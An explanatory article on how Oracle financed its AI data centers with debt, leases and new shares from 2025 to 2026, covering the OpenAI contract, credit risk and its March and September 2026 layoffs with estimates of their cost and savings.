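# Oracle's cost-cutting, credit risk and debt-financed AI data centers, March 2026 and after

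## How Oracle pays for AI data centers

In March 2026 the American software company Oracle was preparing to cut thousands of jobs and had abandoned an expansion of its best-known artificial intelligence (AI) data center, in Abilene, Texas. Analysts were asking what its spending would earn, and the price of insuring its bonds against default had climbed to around its 2008 peak. People with no stake in Oracle paid attention because the company had become a test of whether AI data centers built with borrowed money can pay for themselves. Its larger rivals had built theirs largely with their own cash, while Oracle, as The Stack reported, turned to debt to keep up.

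Oracle built its business on database software, which stores companies' and governments' records, and on programs for accounting, payroll and other office work. Later it began renting out computing power on a large scale, a business it calls cloud infrastructure. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists revenue of $67.4 billion for the year. Cloud services of all kinds brought in 51 percent of that, up from 37 percent two years earlier, and rented infrastructure had grown from about a third of cloud revenue to just over half. The older business of software licenses and support brought in about $24.5 billion, almost exactly what it had two years before. Nearly all its support customers renew every year, so it produces steady cash.

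Oracle's fiscal year runs from 1 June to 31 May and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 therefore closed on 31 May 2026, and the results Oracle published on 10 March 2026 covered its third quarter, from December to February.

Oracle is also a partner in Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the plan at the White House in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Stargate's flagship site is in Abilene, and enough of the financing there is public to trace how the money moves.

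### From construction loan to revenue

The Abilene campus is owned by a joint venture between Crusoe, which designs, builds and operates the site, and two investment partners, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture, not Oracle, borrowed to build it. It borrowed $2.3 billion from JPMorgan for the first two buildings, a $3.4 billion project, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Obtains $2.3B for Data Center Project*. It then borrowed another $7.1 billion for six more buildings from lenders led by JPMorgan, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The full campus is to draw 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the total funding at $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of the owners' money, so about two-thirds was borrowed.

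These are construction loans, which the developer repays from the rent a tenant has promised. The joint venture owes JPMorgan, and Oracle owes the bank nothing. But the bank was relying on the tenant as well as on Crusoe. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), an announcement by Blue Owl's lawyers, described the campus as fully leased for the long term to a single large tenant. If that tenant stopped paying rent, the venture would have little else to repay the loan with, so Oracle's credit supports the loan. In at least one case, Oracle has explicitly guaranteed a landlord's borrowing, up to $3.3 billion.

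Oracle signs lease commitments, which are binding promises to rent a data center for years, often before the building exists. At Abilene the term is 15 years. In the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, held in December 2025, Oracle's finance chief stressed that Oracle pays no rent until the developer hands over a finished data center with its power supply. Before the handover, the commitment appears only in the notes to Oracle's accounts. Afterwards, Oracle records a liability on its balance sheet equal to the future rent, discounted because it falls due over many years. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years totals $15 billion, but discounted at 5.7 percent, the average rate Oracle uses for its leases, the liability is about $9.9 billion.

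The executives are right about timing, which matters for cash, but the promise is still binding. On 31 May 2026, Oracle had about $38 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet and another $260 billion of commitments, nearly all for data centers, that were not yet recorded there.

CRN's trade-press article *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era* reports Oracle's estimates that land, building and power make up about 35 percent of the cost of a large data center project. Chips, networking and storage make up the rest. Most of Oracle's capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, goes on this equipment. Oracle buys it when the building is nearly ready, to shorten the time between paying for it and charging customers for its use.

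Oracle's executives described several ways to get the chips, and each leaves a different debt behind:

- Oracle buys them. This takes the most cash at the start, and Oracle has raised much of that cash by selling bonds. It owes the bondholders, and the whole debt is on its balance sheet: $129.5 billion of notes and other borrowings at the end of fiscal 2026, against $92.6 billion a year earlier.
- The chip vendor rents them to Oracle. Payments start when the customer gets the capacity, so Oracle can pay the vendor out of what the customer pays.
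- The customer brings its own chips. Oracle then has no chips to pay for, though it still owes the rent on the building and may still supply networking gear and staff.
- The customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the chips with the money. Oracle now owes computing service instead of cash, and records the sum as a liability called deferred revenue. It took in $4.6 billion of such prepayments in fiscal 2026.

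The last two are called customer-funded capacity. By March 2026 they had become central to Oracle's argument that it could keep growing without a matching rise in borrowing. Oracle (2026) reported that most of the quarter's new backlog came from large AI contracts on these terms. So far, they have relieved only part of the financial strain. According to figures in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, and customer prepayments reduced its own outlay to $18 billion.

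Finally, the customer, often OpenAI, pays Oracle for computing over several years. Oracle's backlog is the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, which it reports as "remaining performance obligations". The backlog was $553 billion at the end of February 2026, after a very large contract with OpenAI the previous year. Backlog is not cash, and most of it is not on the balance sheet, because customers have promised fees for computing they have not yet received. The unstarted leases are also off the balance sheet, because Oracle does not yet occupy the buildings it has promised to rent.

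Oracle says its cloud contracts generally run for one to five years, however, while its newest leases run for fifteen to nineteen. It acknowledges in its annual report that if a big customer fails to pay or does not renew, Oracle could be left with the space but without the revenue. Oracle would still be bound by its lease if the customer defaulted.

On the December call, an analyst asked what it would take to move a data center from one customer to another if a large customer could not pay. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, answered that the transfer takes hours, because Oracle rents the same machines to all its customers, and that new customers typically fill the capacity within two or three days. His answer addresses the engineering but leaves open what a replacement would pay, and whether anyone would want a gigawatt at once if OpenAI had just failed to pay its bills.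 Oracle is more cautious in its annual report, where it says it may be unable to re-lease such capacity on acceptable terms, "if at all".

### Profitable and short of cash

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, before overheads, interest and tax. Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, put it at 30 to 40 percent for AI infrastructure, compared with 65 to 80 percent for Oracle's cloud services to ordinary businesses. In his example, a six-year contract brings in $60 billion and costs Oracle $39 billion, with $570 million spent before the first revenue arrives and $6.4 billion a year after that. This leaves $21 billion, a gross margin of 35 percent.

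The example is about profit, and profit spreads the price of a chip over the years of its use. Oracle writes off its servers over six years. Cash leaves all at once. Taking equipment as 65 percent of the total cost, and supposing that Oracle buys all of it before opening day with no help from the customer, the same contract looks like this:

| Billions of dollars | Gross profit in the accounts | Cash in or out | Running cash total |
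|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | −0.6 | −25.9 | −25.9 |
| Year 1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | −18.1 |
| Year 2 | 3.6 | 7.8 | −10.3 |
| Year 3 | 3.6 | 7.8 | −2.4 |
| Year 4 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Year 5 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Year 6 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 21.0 |

Both methods end at the same $21 billion, but the project is profitable from its first year of service and does not recover its cash until the fourth. These figures exclude interest, which would come to roughly $3.7 billion if Oracle used all the cash from the project to pay down the debt and the rate were 5.7 percent, as on the ten-year bonds it sold in February 2026. If a customer stopped paying after two years, Oracle would be about $10 billion short before interest, with old chips and thirteen years left on a fifteen-year lease.

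Opening more data centers widens the gap because, as Magouyrk told analysts, the cash flows of separate centers simply add together. Suppose Oracle opened one such center every year. By the time it had paid for the fourth, it would have spent about $57 billion more than it had taken in, while reporting about $19 billion of gross profit. This would happen even if every building were on time and every customer were paying. If Oracle opened more centers each year than the year before, the shortfall would be larger and last longer.

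In fiscal 2026, Oracle earned a net profit of $17.1 billion, helped by a one-time pre-tax gain of $2.7 billion on its stake in the chip designer Ampere. It deducted $7.6 billion of depreciation in calculating that profit, but spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, up from $21.2 billion the year before. Its operations brought in $32 billion of cash. Subtracting capital expenditure left free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion.

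Oracle covered the gap by selling $43 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock. It raised more than it needed, and its cash in hand rose from $10.8 billion to $31.3 billion. It told investors that its cash, operations and available financing would cover its commitments for at least the next twelve months. But because its free cash flow is negative, Oracle must keep finding lenders or slow its building, even in a bad year for the bond market, and it cannot slow down on leases it has already signed.

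### Why lenders and shareholders disagree

Someone who put $1,000 into those ten-year bonds receives $57 a year and gets the $1,000 back in 2036. The bondholder receives no more than that even if AI data centers earn twice what Oracle expects, but may lose part of the $1,000 if they fail badly enough. Lenders therefore care mainly about how much they could lose.

Shareholders own whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. They can lose only what their shares are worth, while their potential gains have no limit. To them, borrowing at 5.7 percent to win a contract with a 35 percent gross margin can look clearly worthwhile, and repeating it ten times can look even better. For lenders, each new bond adds another claim on the same company. Oracle's senior notes rank equally with all its other unsecured senior debt, present and future, so an investor who bought in 2020 at 2.95 percent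 now ranks equally with the holders of tens of billions of dollars of newer debt and gets no extra interest.

Selling new shares raises money that Oracle never has to repay, which reassures lenders, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

Credit-rating agencies grade borrowers by credit risk. Standard and Poor's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. BBB- is the lowest investment grade, and anything below it is junk. This matters because many insurers and funds have rules that limit how much junk debt they can hold. Moody's uses different labels for an equivalent scale. In March 2026 it rated Oracle Baa2, two steps above junk and lower than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt*).

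The interest rate on some of Oracle's loans depends on its credit rating. Under a $10 billion credit line arranged in March 2026, Oracle pays between 0.875 and 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate. If it drew the full amount, the difference between the highest and lowest rates would be $62.5 million a year, which is small for a company of this size. The rate on new bonds matters far more. One extra percentage point on the $43 billion of bonds Oracle sold in fiscal 2026 would add $430 million a year in interest until the bonds came due, and some of them run to 2066.

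Oracle's management has sided with the lenders on this point, at least in its public statements. On the December call, its finance chief called keeping an investment-grade rating a "foundational principle" and said the company would expand further only where the work met its profit requirements and capital was available on favorable terms.

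## September 2025 to February 2026: the OpenAI contract and the money it required

On 9 September 2025, Oracle (2025) reported a backlog of $455 billion, more than four times the figure of a year earlier. It had signed four very large contracts with three customers that quarter. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, forecast that revenue from rented infrastructure would rise from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion in fiscal 2030, and said Oracle already had contracts for most of that revenue. The shares jumped more than 40 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. The company was briefly worth almost $1 trillion, and its co-founder, Larry Ellison, was the richest person in the world for a few hours.

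### The contract with OpenAI

OpenAI promised to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027, people familiar with the agreement told *The Wall Street Journal*. The contract covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly four times the planned size of the Abilene campus, and accounts for most of the $317 billion of contracts Oracle announced that quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*.

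Spread evenly, $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year, but the payments almost certainly start lower. Catz forecast $73 billion in infrastructure revenue from all customers in fiscal 2028, the first full fiscal year after the contract begins. If OpenAI paid $60 billion of that, only $13 billion would come from all other customers, less than Oracle expected to earn from infrastructure in fiscal 2026. A lower start also fits Oracle's June 2025 disclosure to investors of a contract with an unnamed customer that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from 2027. Oninvest's *Oracle signs one of the largest cloud contracts in history with OpenAI* identifies that disclosure as the first hint of the OpenAI deal.

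OpenAI's revenue at the time was about $10 billion a year, according to TechSpot, so the average payment of $60 billion a year was six times its revenue. Oracle had to build the capacity first. Magouyrk's example contract, worth $10 billion a year, needed about $25 billion of equipment. At the same ratio, $60 billion a year would need about $150 billion, less whatever the customer or the chip vendors supplied. Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 was $6.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

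### Borrowing in the autumn

Oracle first raised money by selling $18 billion of bonds on 24 September 2025, the second-largest sale of investment-grade corporate bonds in the United States that year. Orders reached nearly $88 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). With that much demand, the banks could lower the premium over US government bonds on the longest bond, a 40-year bond, from an initial 1.65 percentage points to 1.37.

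Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said lenders were so willing because Oracle already had customers for its data centers: "They've already come, contracts are in place, the demand is there." Signed contracts are good evidence that the data centers won't sit empty, but weaker evidence that the customers can pay. The research firm CreditSights estimated that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028. Catz's departure as chief executive, announced the same week, worried Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies, who wondered whether Oracle would keep the cost discipline she was known for.

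The day before the bond sale, Oracle and OpenAI had announced plans for new data centers in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest (Oracle, 2025). Developers rather than Oracle would borrow to build them, as at Abilene. In October, Amodeo reported in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres* that banks were about to offer other lenders a share of $38 billion in loans for two sites that Vantage Data Centers was developing for Oracle. It was the largest debt deal for AI infrastructure to come to market so far. Two weeks later, banks made another loan of about $18 billion, described in Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

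| Date | Amount | Borrower | Lenders | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | $18 billion | Oracle | Bond investors, through Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC and JPMorgan | Six bonds; the longest runs 40 years at 1.37 points above US government bonds |
| Late October 2025 | $23.25 billion | Vantage, for a site in Texas | JPMorgan, Mitsubishi UFJ and others | Four years, with two one-year extensions; about 2.5 points above a benchmark rate |
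| Late October 2025 | $14.75 billion | Vantage, for a site in Wisconsin | JPMorgan, Mitsubishi UFJ and others | Same as for Texas |
| Early November 2025 | About $18 billion | A data center project in New Mexico | About 20 banks, led by Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ | Project loan, which the lenders expect to recover from the project's own income |

Together these debts come to $74 billion in a little over six weeks. Oracle itself owed $18 billion of that, and repayment of the other $56 billion depends on the rent Oracle pays.

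Even with both extensions, the Vantage loans fall due after six years, while Oracle's newest leases run for fifteen to nineteen. Vantage pays only interest during construction and starts to repay the principal once the data centers operate. Unless it can repay everything within those six years, it will have to find new lenders while the lease still has many years to run, and what they charge will depend on how creditworthy Oracle looks by then.

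### The December results

On 10 December 2025, Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog had grown by another $68 billion to $523 billion, with new commitments from Meta, the chip designer Nvidia and others. This made Oracle slightly less dependent on OpenAI. But its finance chief, Doug Kehring, told analysts that capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 would be about $15 billion higher than Oracle had planned in September. That raised the plan from $35 billion to roughly $50 billion, as CIO Dive confirmed.

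Kehring said the new customers wanted capacity that would be ready soon. Oracle therefore had to buy the equipment sooner, but could also charge for it sooner. The new contracts would add $4 billion to revenue in fiscal 2027. But Oracle kept its revenue forecast for fiscal 2026 at $67 billion, so investors learned of $15 billion in extra spending that year with no extra revenue.

Oracle spent about $12 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, when analysts expected $8.25 billion, and its operations brought in only $2.1 billion of cash. Cloud revenue fell just short of forecasts. The day after it reported these results, Oracle's shares dropped 11 percent to $198.85, their biggest fall since January (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). They had already lost about a third of their value since their record in September. The price of insuring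 Oracle's debt rose to its highest since 2009.

Oracle said on the call that its backlog had grown more than fivefold in a year, but the part due within the next twelve months had grown by only 40 percent. Most of the new revenue was years away while the bills were already arriving, which helps explain the investors' impatience.

On the same call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how much money Oracle needed to raise. Magouyrk said an exact figure was hard to give because it depended on how many customers brought their own chips and how many vendors agreed to rent theirs. He said he had seen analysts' estimates of as much as $100 billion and expected Oracle to need less, "if not substantially less", but he gave no estimate of his own. Before the results, Kirk Materne of the investment bank Evercore ISI had written that investors also wanted to hear how Oracle would change its spending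 if OpenAI's demand changed.

Mark Murphy of JPMorgan was more sympathetic. He thought investors kept expecting new spending to produce revenue faster than it could. The December figures don't show whether he was right, because Oracle would report rising spending and negative free cash flow at this stage whether or not customers eventually paid for the capacity it was building.

### Banks with loans they could not sell

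Banks that arrange a loan of $38 billion usually sell most of it to other banks and investors. Whatever they can't sell stays on their books and uses up the amount they are willing to risk on one company. By early February 2026, the banks were struggling to sell the Vantage loans, according to *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026), an article in the capital markets trade publication IFR. Treasury & Risk reported in December that some banks with construction loans linked to Oracle had been buying insurance against an Oracle default.

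At the start of February, the trade publication Capacity covered a note in which analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that US banks were pulling back from lending to Oracle-linked data center projects. If they were right, Oracle could not solve the problem by selling more of its own bonds, because developers need loans to put up the buildings that Oracle rents.

The public record supports a milder version of this claim. Foreign banks had been prominent among the lenders from the start (three of the four banks leading the New Mexico loan were Japanese or French), so their presence alone is weak evidence that American banks had left. American banks had also not stopped working on these projects altogether. In April 2026 Bank of America was in talks with the bond investor Pimco over roughly $14 billion of debt for an Oracle data center in Michigan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pimco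 Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). A bank that brings in a bond investor to supply the money may have little room for more Oracle risk, but it is not refusing to deal with Oracle at any price.

Investors who bought Oracle's bonds in September had more than $1 billion of paper losses by February. One group of investors filed a class action alleging that Oracle had misled them about how much debt it would need to fulfil the OpenAI contract. Oracle's bonds still had investment-grade ratings, but they had traded like junk bonds for weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026).

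### The February plan

On 1 February 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half from a single bond sale and the other half from equity. The equity would include preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares, and up to $20 billion of ordinary shares sold gradually on the stock market.

Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds the next day. Bonds are usually the cheapest of the three sources for shareholders if things go well, but Oracle has to pay the interest even in bad years. Existing bondholders also bear part of the cost, as they do with any new debt of equal rank.

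Oracle raised $5 billion from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which turns into ordinary shares on a set date whether or not its owner wants it to. Until then it pays a dividend of 6.5 percent, or $325 million, a year. Oracle may pay this in cash or, within limits, in shares, and generally cannot pay dividends on its ordinary shares while it is behind on the preferred dividends. Oracle (2026) set out these terms in a securities filing. Bondholders like this arrangement because the preferred stock ranks behind their bonds and Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion.

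How many ordinary shares the owner eventually gets depends on the share price. Oracle sold the preferred stock in units of $50 when its shares stood at $160.06, with a conversion premium of 25 percent, according to IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026). That premium puts a second threshold at about $200. Under the usual formula for such securities:

- If the shares are below $160.06 at conversion, each unit becomes 0.312 of a share. At $120, that is worth about $37.50, so the owner has taken the loss.
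- If they are between $160.06 and about $200, the owner gets $50 worth of shares, and the first 25 percent of any rise goes to the existing shareholders.
- If they are above $200, each unit becomes 0.25 of a share. At $240, that is worth about $60, while $50 put into ordinary shares at the start would have grown to $75.

The buyer takes the risk of a fall in the share price and gives up part of any rise in exchange for a much larger dividend than the ordinary shares pay. Existing shareholders bear the cost of that dividend now, and the new shares will dilute their holdings later.

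The third source is an at-the-market program, in which banks acting for Oracle sell new shares in ordinary daily trading at the market price. Oracle chooses when to sell and how many. Existing shareholders bear the whole burden, because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company, and a lower price means more new shares. Raising $20 billion takes about 125 million shares at $160.06 each, but about 147 million at $136.48, the price to which Oracle's shares had fallen by the end of that week.

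The preferred stock accounts for all the equity that TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* lists for fiscal 2026, so Oracle had raised little or nothing through the at-the-market program by 31 May 2026.

### What the bond pledge was for

Oracle also said that it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. This was meant to reassure investors who feared another huge sale within a few months. If Oracle had to offer a higher yield to attract buyers to that sale, its older bonds would fall in price until they yielded as much. A ten-year bond loses roughly 5 percent of its price when its yield rises by 0.7 percentage points. Something close to this had happened to investors who bought Oracle's bonds in September. The extra yield that investors demanded on those bonds had risen by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, according to the bond manager TwentyFour Asset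 Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). Investors who expect this to happen again demand a higher yield before they buy, which raises Oracle's borrowing costs.

The pledge seems to have worked. Oracle's existing ten-year bonds had been trading at about 175 basis points above US government bonds, and the new ones sold at 145. If that difference of 30 basis points applied to all $25 billion, it would save Oracle $75 million a year. The average US company rated in the BBB range still paid only about 95. Orders for the new bonds peaked at around $129 billion, a record, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because the September sale also drew enormous demand and its buyers lost money within months.

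The equity half of the plan addressed a different fear, that Oracle would lose its investment-grade rating by borrowing so much. Moody's, Standard and Poor's and Fitch all left their ratings unchanged, but the first two kept a negative outlook, a warning that a downgrade may follow.

Oracle's wording, "does not expect", was weaker than a promise, and the company warned in the same announcement that new business opportunities might make it reconsider how much capital it needed. The statement also covered only bonds. Oracle could still borrow from banks, and it arranged its $10 billion credit line the following month. It could also still sign leases, which developers could keep borrowing against.

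### Relief for lenders and doubts among shareholders

Bank of America analysts Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee thought the plan had dealt with "the key risk going into 2026", which was uncertainty about how much the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers, would borrow. Oracle had now said how much it would borrow and when. Meta's bonds also gained slightly on the Monday, which the analysts took as a sign that the relief extended beyond Oracle. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, contrast this view with what happened to Oracle's shares.

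The analysts were writing about the supply of bonds. The rise in bond prices supports them on that question, but it does not show that Oracle had become a safer business. Their employer was one of the banks selling Oracle's bonds, preferred stock and ordinary shares that year, though this may not have influenced what they wrote.

Shareholders fared less well. Oracle's shares were up about 2 percent on Monday morning. Over the weekend *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and at noon Oracle posted on X that this had "zero impact" on its financial relationship with OpenAI. It added that it was highly confident OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments. The shares promptly lost their gain and ended the day lower. Lichtenberg and Roytburg blame the post. The timing fits, and by vouching for OpenAI's ability to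 raise money, Oracle drew attention to its need to do so.

The plan set out how Oracle would pay for its data centers in 2026, but Oracle still depended on OpenAI for most of the revenue that was supposed to justify them, and that revenue would come later. The plan also moved part of the risk from lenders to shareholders, which helps explain why the two groups reacted differently. By the end of the week the shares were about 60 percent below their September peak, and IFR pointed out that each further fall would make the planned share sales more costly to existing shareholders.

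Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) raised the question at the time of whether $50 billion was enough. Forecasts compiled by the data company LSEG and cited by IFR put Oracle's free cash flow at minus $23.6 billion in fiscal 2026, minus $21.4 billion in fiscal 2027 and minus $17.9 billion in fiscal 2028, a total shortfall of about $63 billion. The September bonds and the full February plan together would have covered that, not counting ordinary dividends and the repayment of old debt.

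The first forecast was almost exactly right. The second assumed capital expenditure of $62 billion for all of fiscal 2027, but Oracle spent almost half of that in the first quarter, before counting customers' prepayments.

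## March 2026: job cuts to save cash

Oracle's February plan depended on investors providing tens of billions of dollars, but the company could cut its payroll without asking them. On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs because its data centers had left it short of cash. According to Babu's summary of the story for Reuters, *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise*, the cuts would reach divisions across the company, perhaps within the month, and go further than Oracle's usual rolling layoffs. Some would be in job categories that Oracle expected to shrink because of AI. Oracle had also told staff that week that it would review many open positions in its cloud division, effectively slowing or freezing hiring there. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Oracle declined to comment.

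Oracle soon gave the story some support in its next quarterly filing. It already had a restructuring plan for fiscal 2026, a budget for severance pay, ending contracts early and other costs of shrinking parts of the business. On 9 March, Gerut reported that Oracle expected the plan to cost up to $1.6 billion and had recorded about $826 million of that. In the filing, Oracle raised the maximum to $2.1 billion. It had recorded $982 million by the end of February, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026), so it had about $1.1 billion left for further cuts.

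At about six in the morning local time on 31 March, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries began receiving emails from "Oracle Leadership", with no warning from their managers. Oracle told them that it was eliminating their jobs "as a part of a broader organizational change" and that this was their last working day, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* (2026). They would get severance pay after signing their termination papers. Oracle's shares rose more than 4 percent that day.

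### How many jobs

Oracle did not say how many people it had laid off. CNBC's sources put the number in the thousands. Employees posting on Reddit and on Blind, a forum for office workers, said some units had lost at least 30 percent of their staff, but people in the worst-hit teams have the most reason to post.

Analysts at TD Cowen estimated 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts, the figure that was repeated most widely. The Next Web put the top of that range in its headline and gave the share of the workforce as roughly 18 percent, which also matches only the top, since 20,000 cuts would be about 12 percent.

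Oracle published the first official count in June. Its annual report listed about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, down 21,000, or 13 percent, from about 162,000 a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, treated this decline as the number of jobs cut, but it is a net figure that also reflects hiring, resignations and retirements. Oracle could therefore have laid off more or fewer than 21,000 people.

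The figure also covers twelve months, and Oracle was cutting jobs long before March. It recorded $402 million of restructuring costs in the quarter to August 2025, according to Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Subtracting the running totals that Oracle later published gives approximate figures for the rest of the year:

| Quarter | Restructuring cost recorded |
|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | $400 million |
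| September to November 2025 | $420 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $160 million |
| March to May 2026 | $820 million |

Less than half of the cost fell in the quarter that included the 31 March emails. This suggests that more than half of the year's layoffs came earlier, but cost is only a rough guide to the number of people laid off, because severance pay varies greatly between countries and Oracle may record the cost before people leave.

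The same figures cast some doubt on the top of TD Cowen's range. If the $820 million covered 30,000 dismissals, each would have cost about $27,000, compared with about $41,000 for 20,000 dismissals. Over the whole year, Oracle recorded costs of about $86,000 per net job lost. A round of 30,000 is still possible if many of those dismissed worked in low-wage countries and Oracle was hiring heavily at the same time.

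Restructuring and related costs for the year came to $1.84 billion, compared with $374 million the year before. Some of this was still owed, although Cyprus Mail, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, described it as money spent. Under the fiscal 2026 plan, Oracle had recorded $1.8 billion of costs and paid $1.24 billion in cash by 31 May. The layoffs came too late to save much cash that year, because the employees dismissed on 31 March had been gone for only two months when the fiscal year ended, and Oracle had to pay them severance.

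### How much the cuts could save

TD Cowen estimated that the cuts would free up $8 to $10 billion. *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as annual payroll savings. On that reading, each lost job would save between $333,000 ($10 billion over 30,000 jobs) and $400,000 ($8 billion over 20,000). This is very high for Oracle, because about 92,000 of its 141,000 remaining employees work outside the United States, and Oracle says it holds down expenses by hiring in countries where skilled people cost less.

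Oracle's accounts allow a rough check of the savings. In its June results, Oracle (2026) listed the year's spending on the four kinds of work that employ most of its staff: $10.3 billion on research and development, $8.3 billion on sales and marketing, $4.6 billion on services such as consulting, and $1.6 billion on administration. These total $24.8 billion, or about $153,000 for each of the 162,000 people Oracle employed at the start of the year. At that rate, cutting 21,000 jobs would save about $3.2 billion a year.

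This rough calculation understates the cost per person by counting every employee. About 28,000 of those who remained in May worked in cloud and software operations or in hardware, and their pay is mostly in other parts of the accounts. Dividing by only the 113,000 who worked in the four areas raises the cost to $219,000 per person, which is probably too high because more people worked there earlier in the year. The calculation also overstates cash pay, because the $24.8 billion includes things that are not pay, such as computer equipment, and $4.2 billion of pay in Oracle's shares, which uses no cash.

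| Method | Cost per job | Yearly saving from 21,000 jobs | Share of fiscal 2026 cash shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen's estimate, read as yearly | $333,000 to $400,000 | $7.0 to $8.4 billion | 30 to 35% |
| Four areas' spending, divided among all 162,000 employees | $153,000 | $3.2 billion | 14% |
| The same spending, divided among the 113,000 who worked there in May | $219,000 | $4.6 billion | 19% |
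| The same, without pay in shares | $182,000 | $3.8 billion | 16% |

All of these methods assume that those who left cost as much as the average employee. If Oracle mainly cut experienced Americans, the saving would be larger, but the emails also went to employees in India and Mexico. Even so, TD Cowen's forecast is hard to reach. Saving $8 to $10 billion a year would mean cutting Oracle's spending in the four areas by 32 to 40 percent, while its workforce shrank by 13 percent. At $153,000 each, cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would save $3.1 to $4.6 billion a year, so the forecast would be easier to believe as a total over two or three years.

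Oracle's free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was minus $23.7 billion, the shortfall shown in the table. A saving of $3.2 billion would have covered about a seventh of it, and even TD Cowen's full $10 billion would have covered less than half. In the summer of 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion a quarter, or about $3.2 billion every ten days, before deducting customer prepayments.

The saving from the layoffs looks more useful for paying Oracle's interest than for funding data centers. Oracle paid for its servers once, but it will owe interest on its bonds for decades, and a smaller payroll also saves money every year. Interest expense was $1.44 billion in the quarter to May 2026, or about $5.8 billion a year at that rate. A lasting saving of $3.2 billion a year would cover more than half of that. It would also recover the $1.8 billion restructuring cost in about seven months.

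The first results after the March cuts showed a much smaller saving. Between March and May 2026, Oracle spent $6.28 billion in the four areas, $292 million less than in the same months of 2025. The saving equals about $1.2 billion a year, and almost a third of it came from lower stock-based pay. Over the same period, Oracle's quarterly interest expense rose by $460 million, more than offsetting the saving.

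One quarter is too short to judge by, though. The March layoffs came a month into the quarter, and without any layoffs, pay rises and hiring would probably have increased spending. Over all of fiscal 2026, spending in the four areas was almost flat while revenue grew 17 percent.

Oracle nevertheless credited "operating efficiency actions" and revenue growth for a record adjusted operating profit of $8.6 billion that quarter. This figure excludes $823 million of restructuring and related costs, so it includes the savings from the layoffs but not their cost. After subtracting those costs and the other expenses Oracle excluded, operating profit was $6.1 billion.

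### More cuts in September

By the end of May, Oracle had recorded about $1.8 billion of its $2.1 billion restructuring budget. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* relayed a report that the company was preparing further cuts, which would shrink some teams by more than 10%.

On Friday, 11 September, Oracle added $700 million to the budget to cover "additional actions that we expect to take", bringing the total to about $2.8 billion. It began laying people off the following Monday. As in March, it told employees by email that their jobs had been cut as part of a broader organizational change and that this was their last working day. Oracle did not disclose how many people it laid off, and it continued to hire for AI and data center jobs, according to Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*.

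Oracle had about $1 billion of the enlarged budget left to record after May. At the fiscal 2026 rate of $86,000 per net job cut, that would cover a further net reduction of nearly 12,000 jobs. This is only a rough guide, since Oracle may not spend the whole budget and may use some of it to end contracts.

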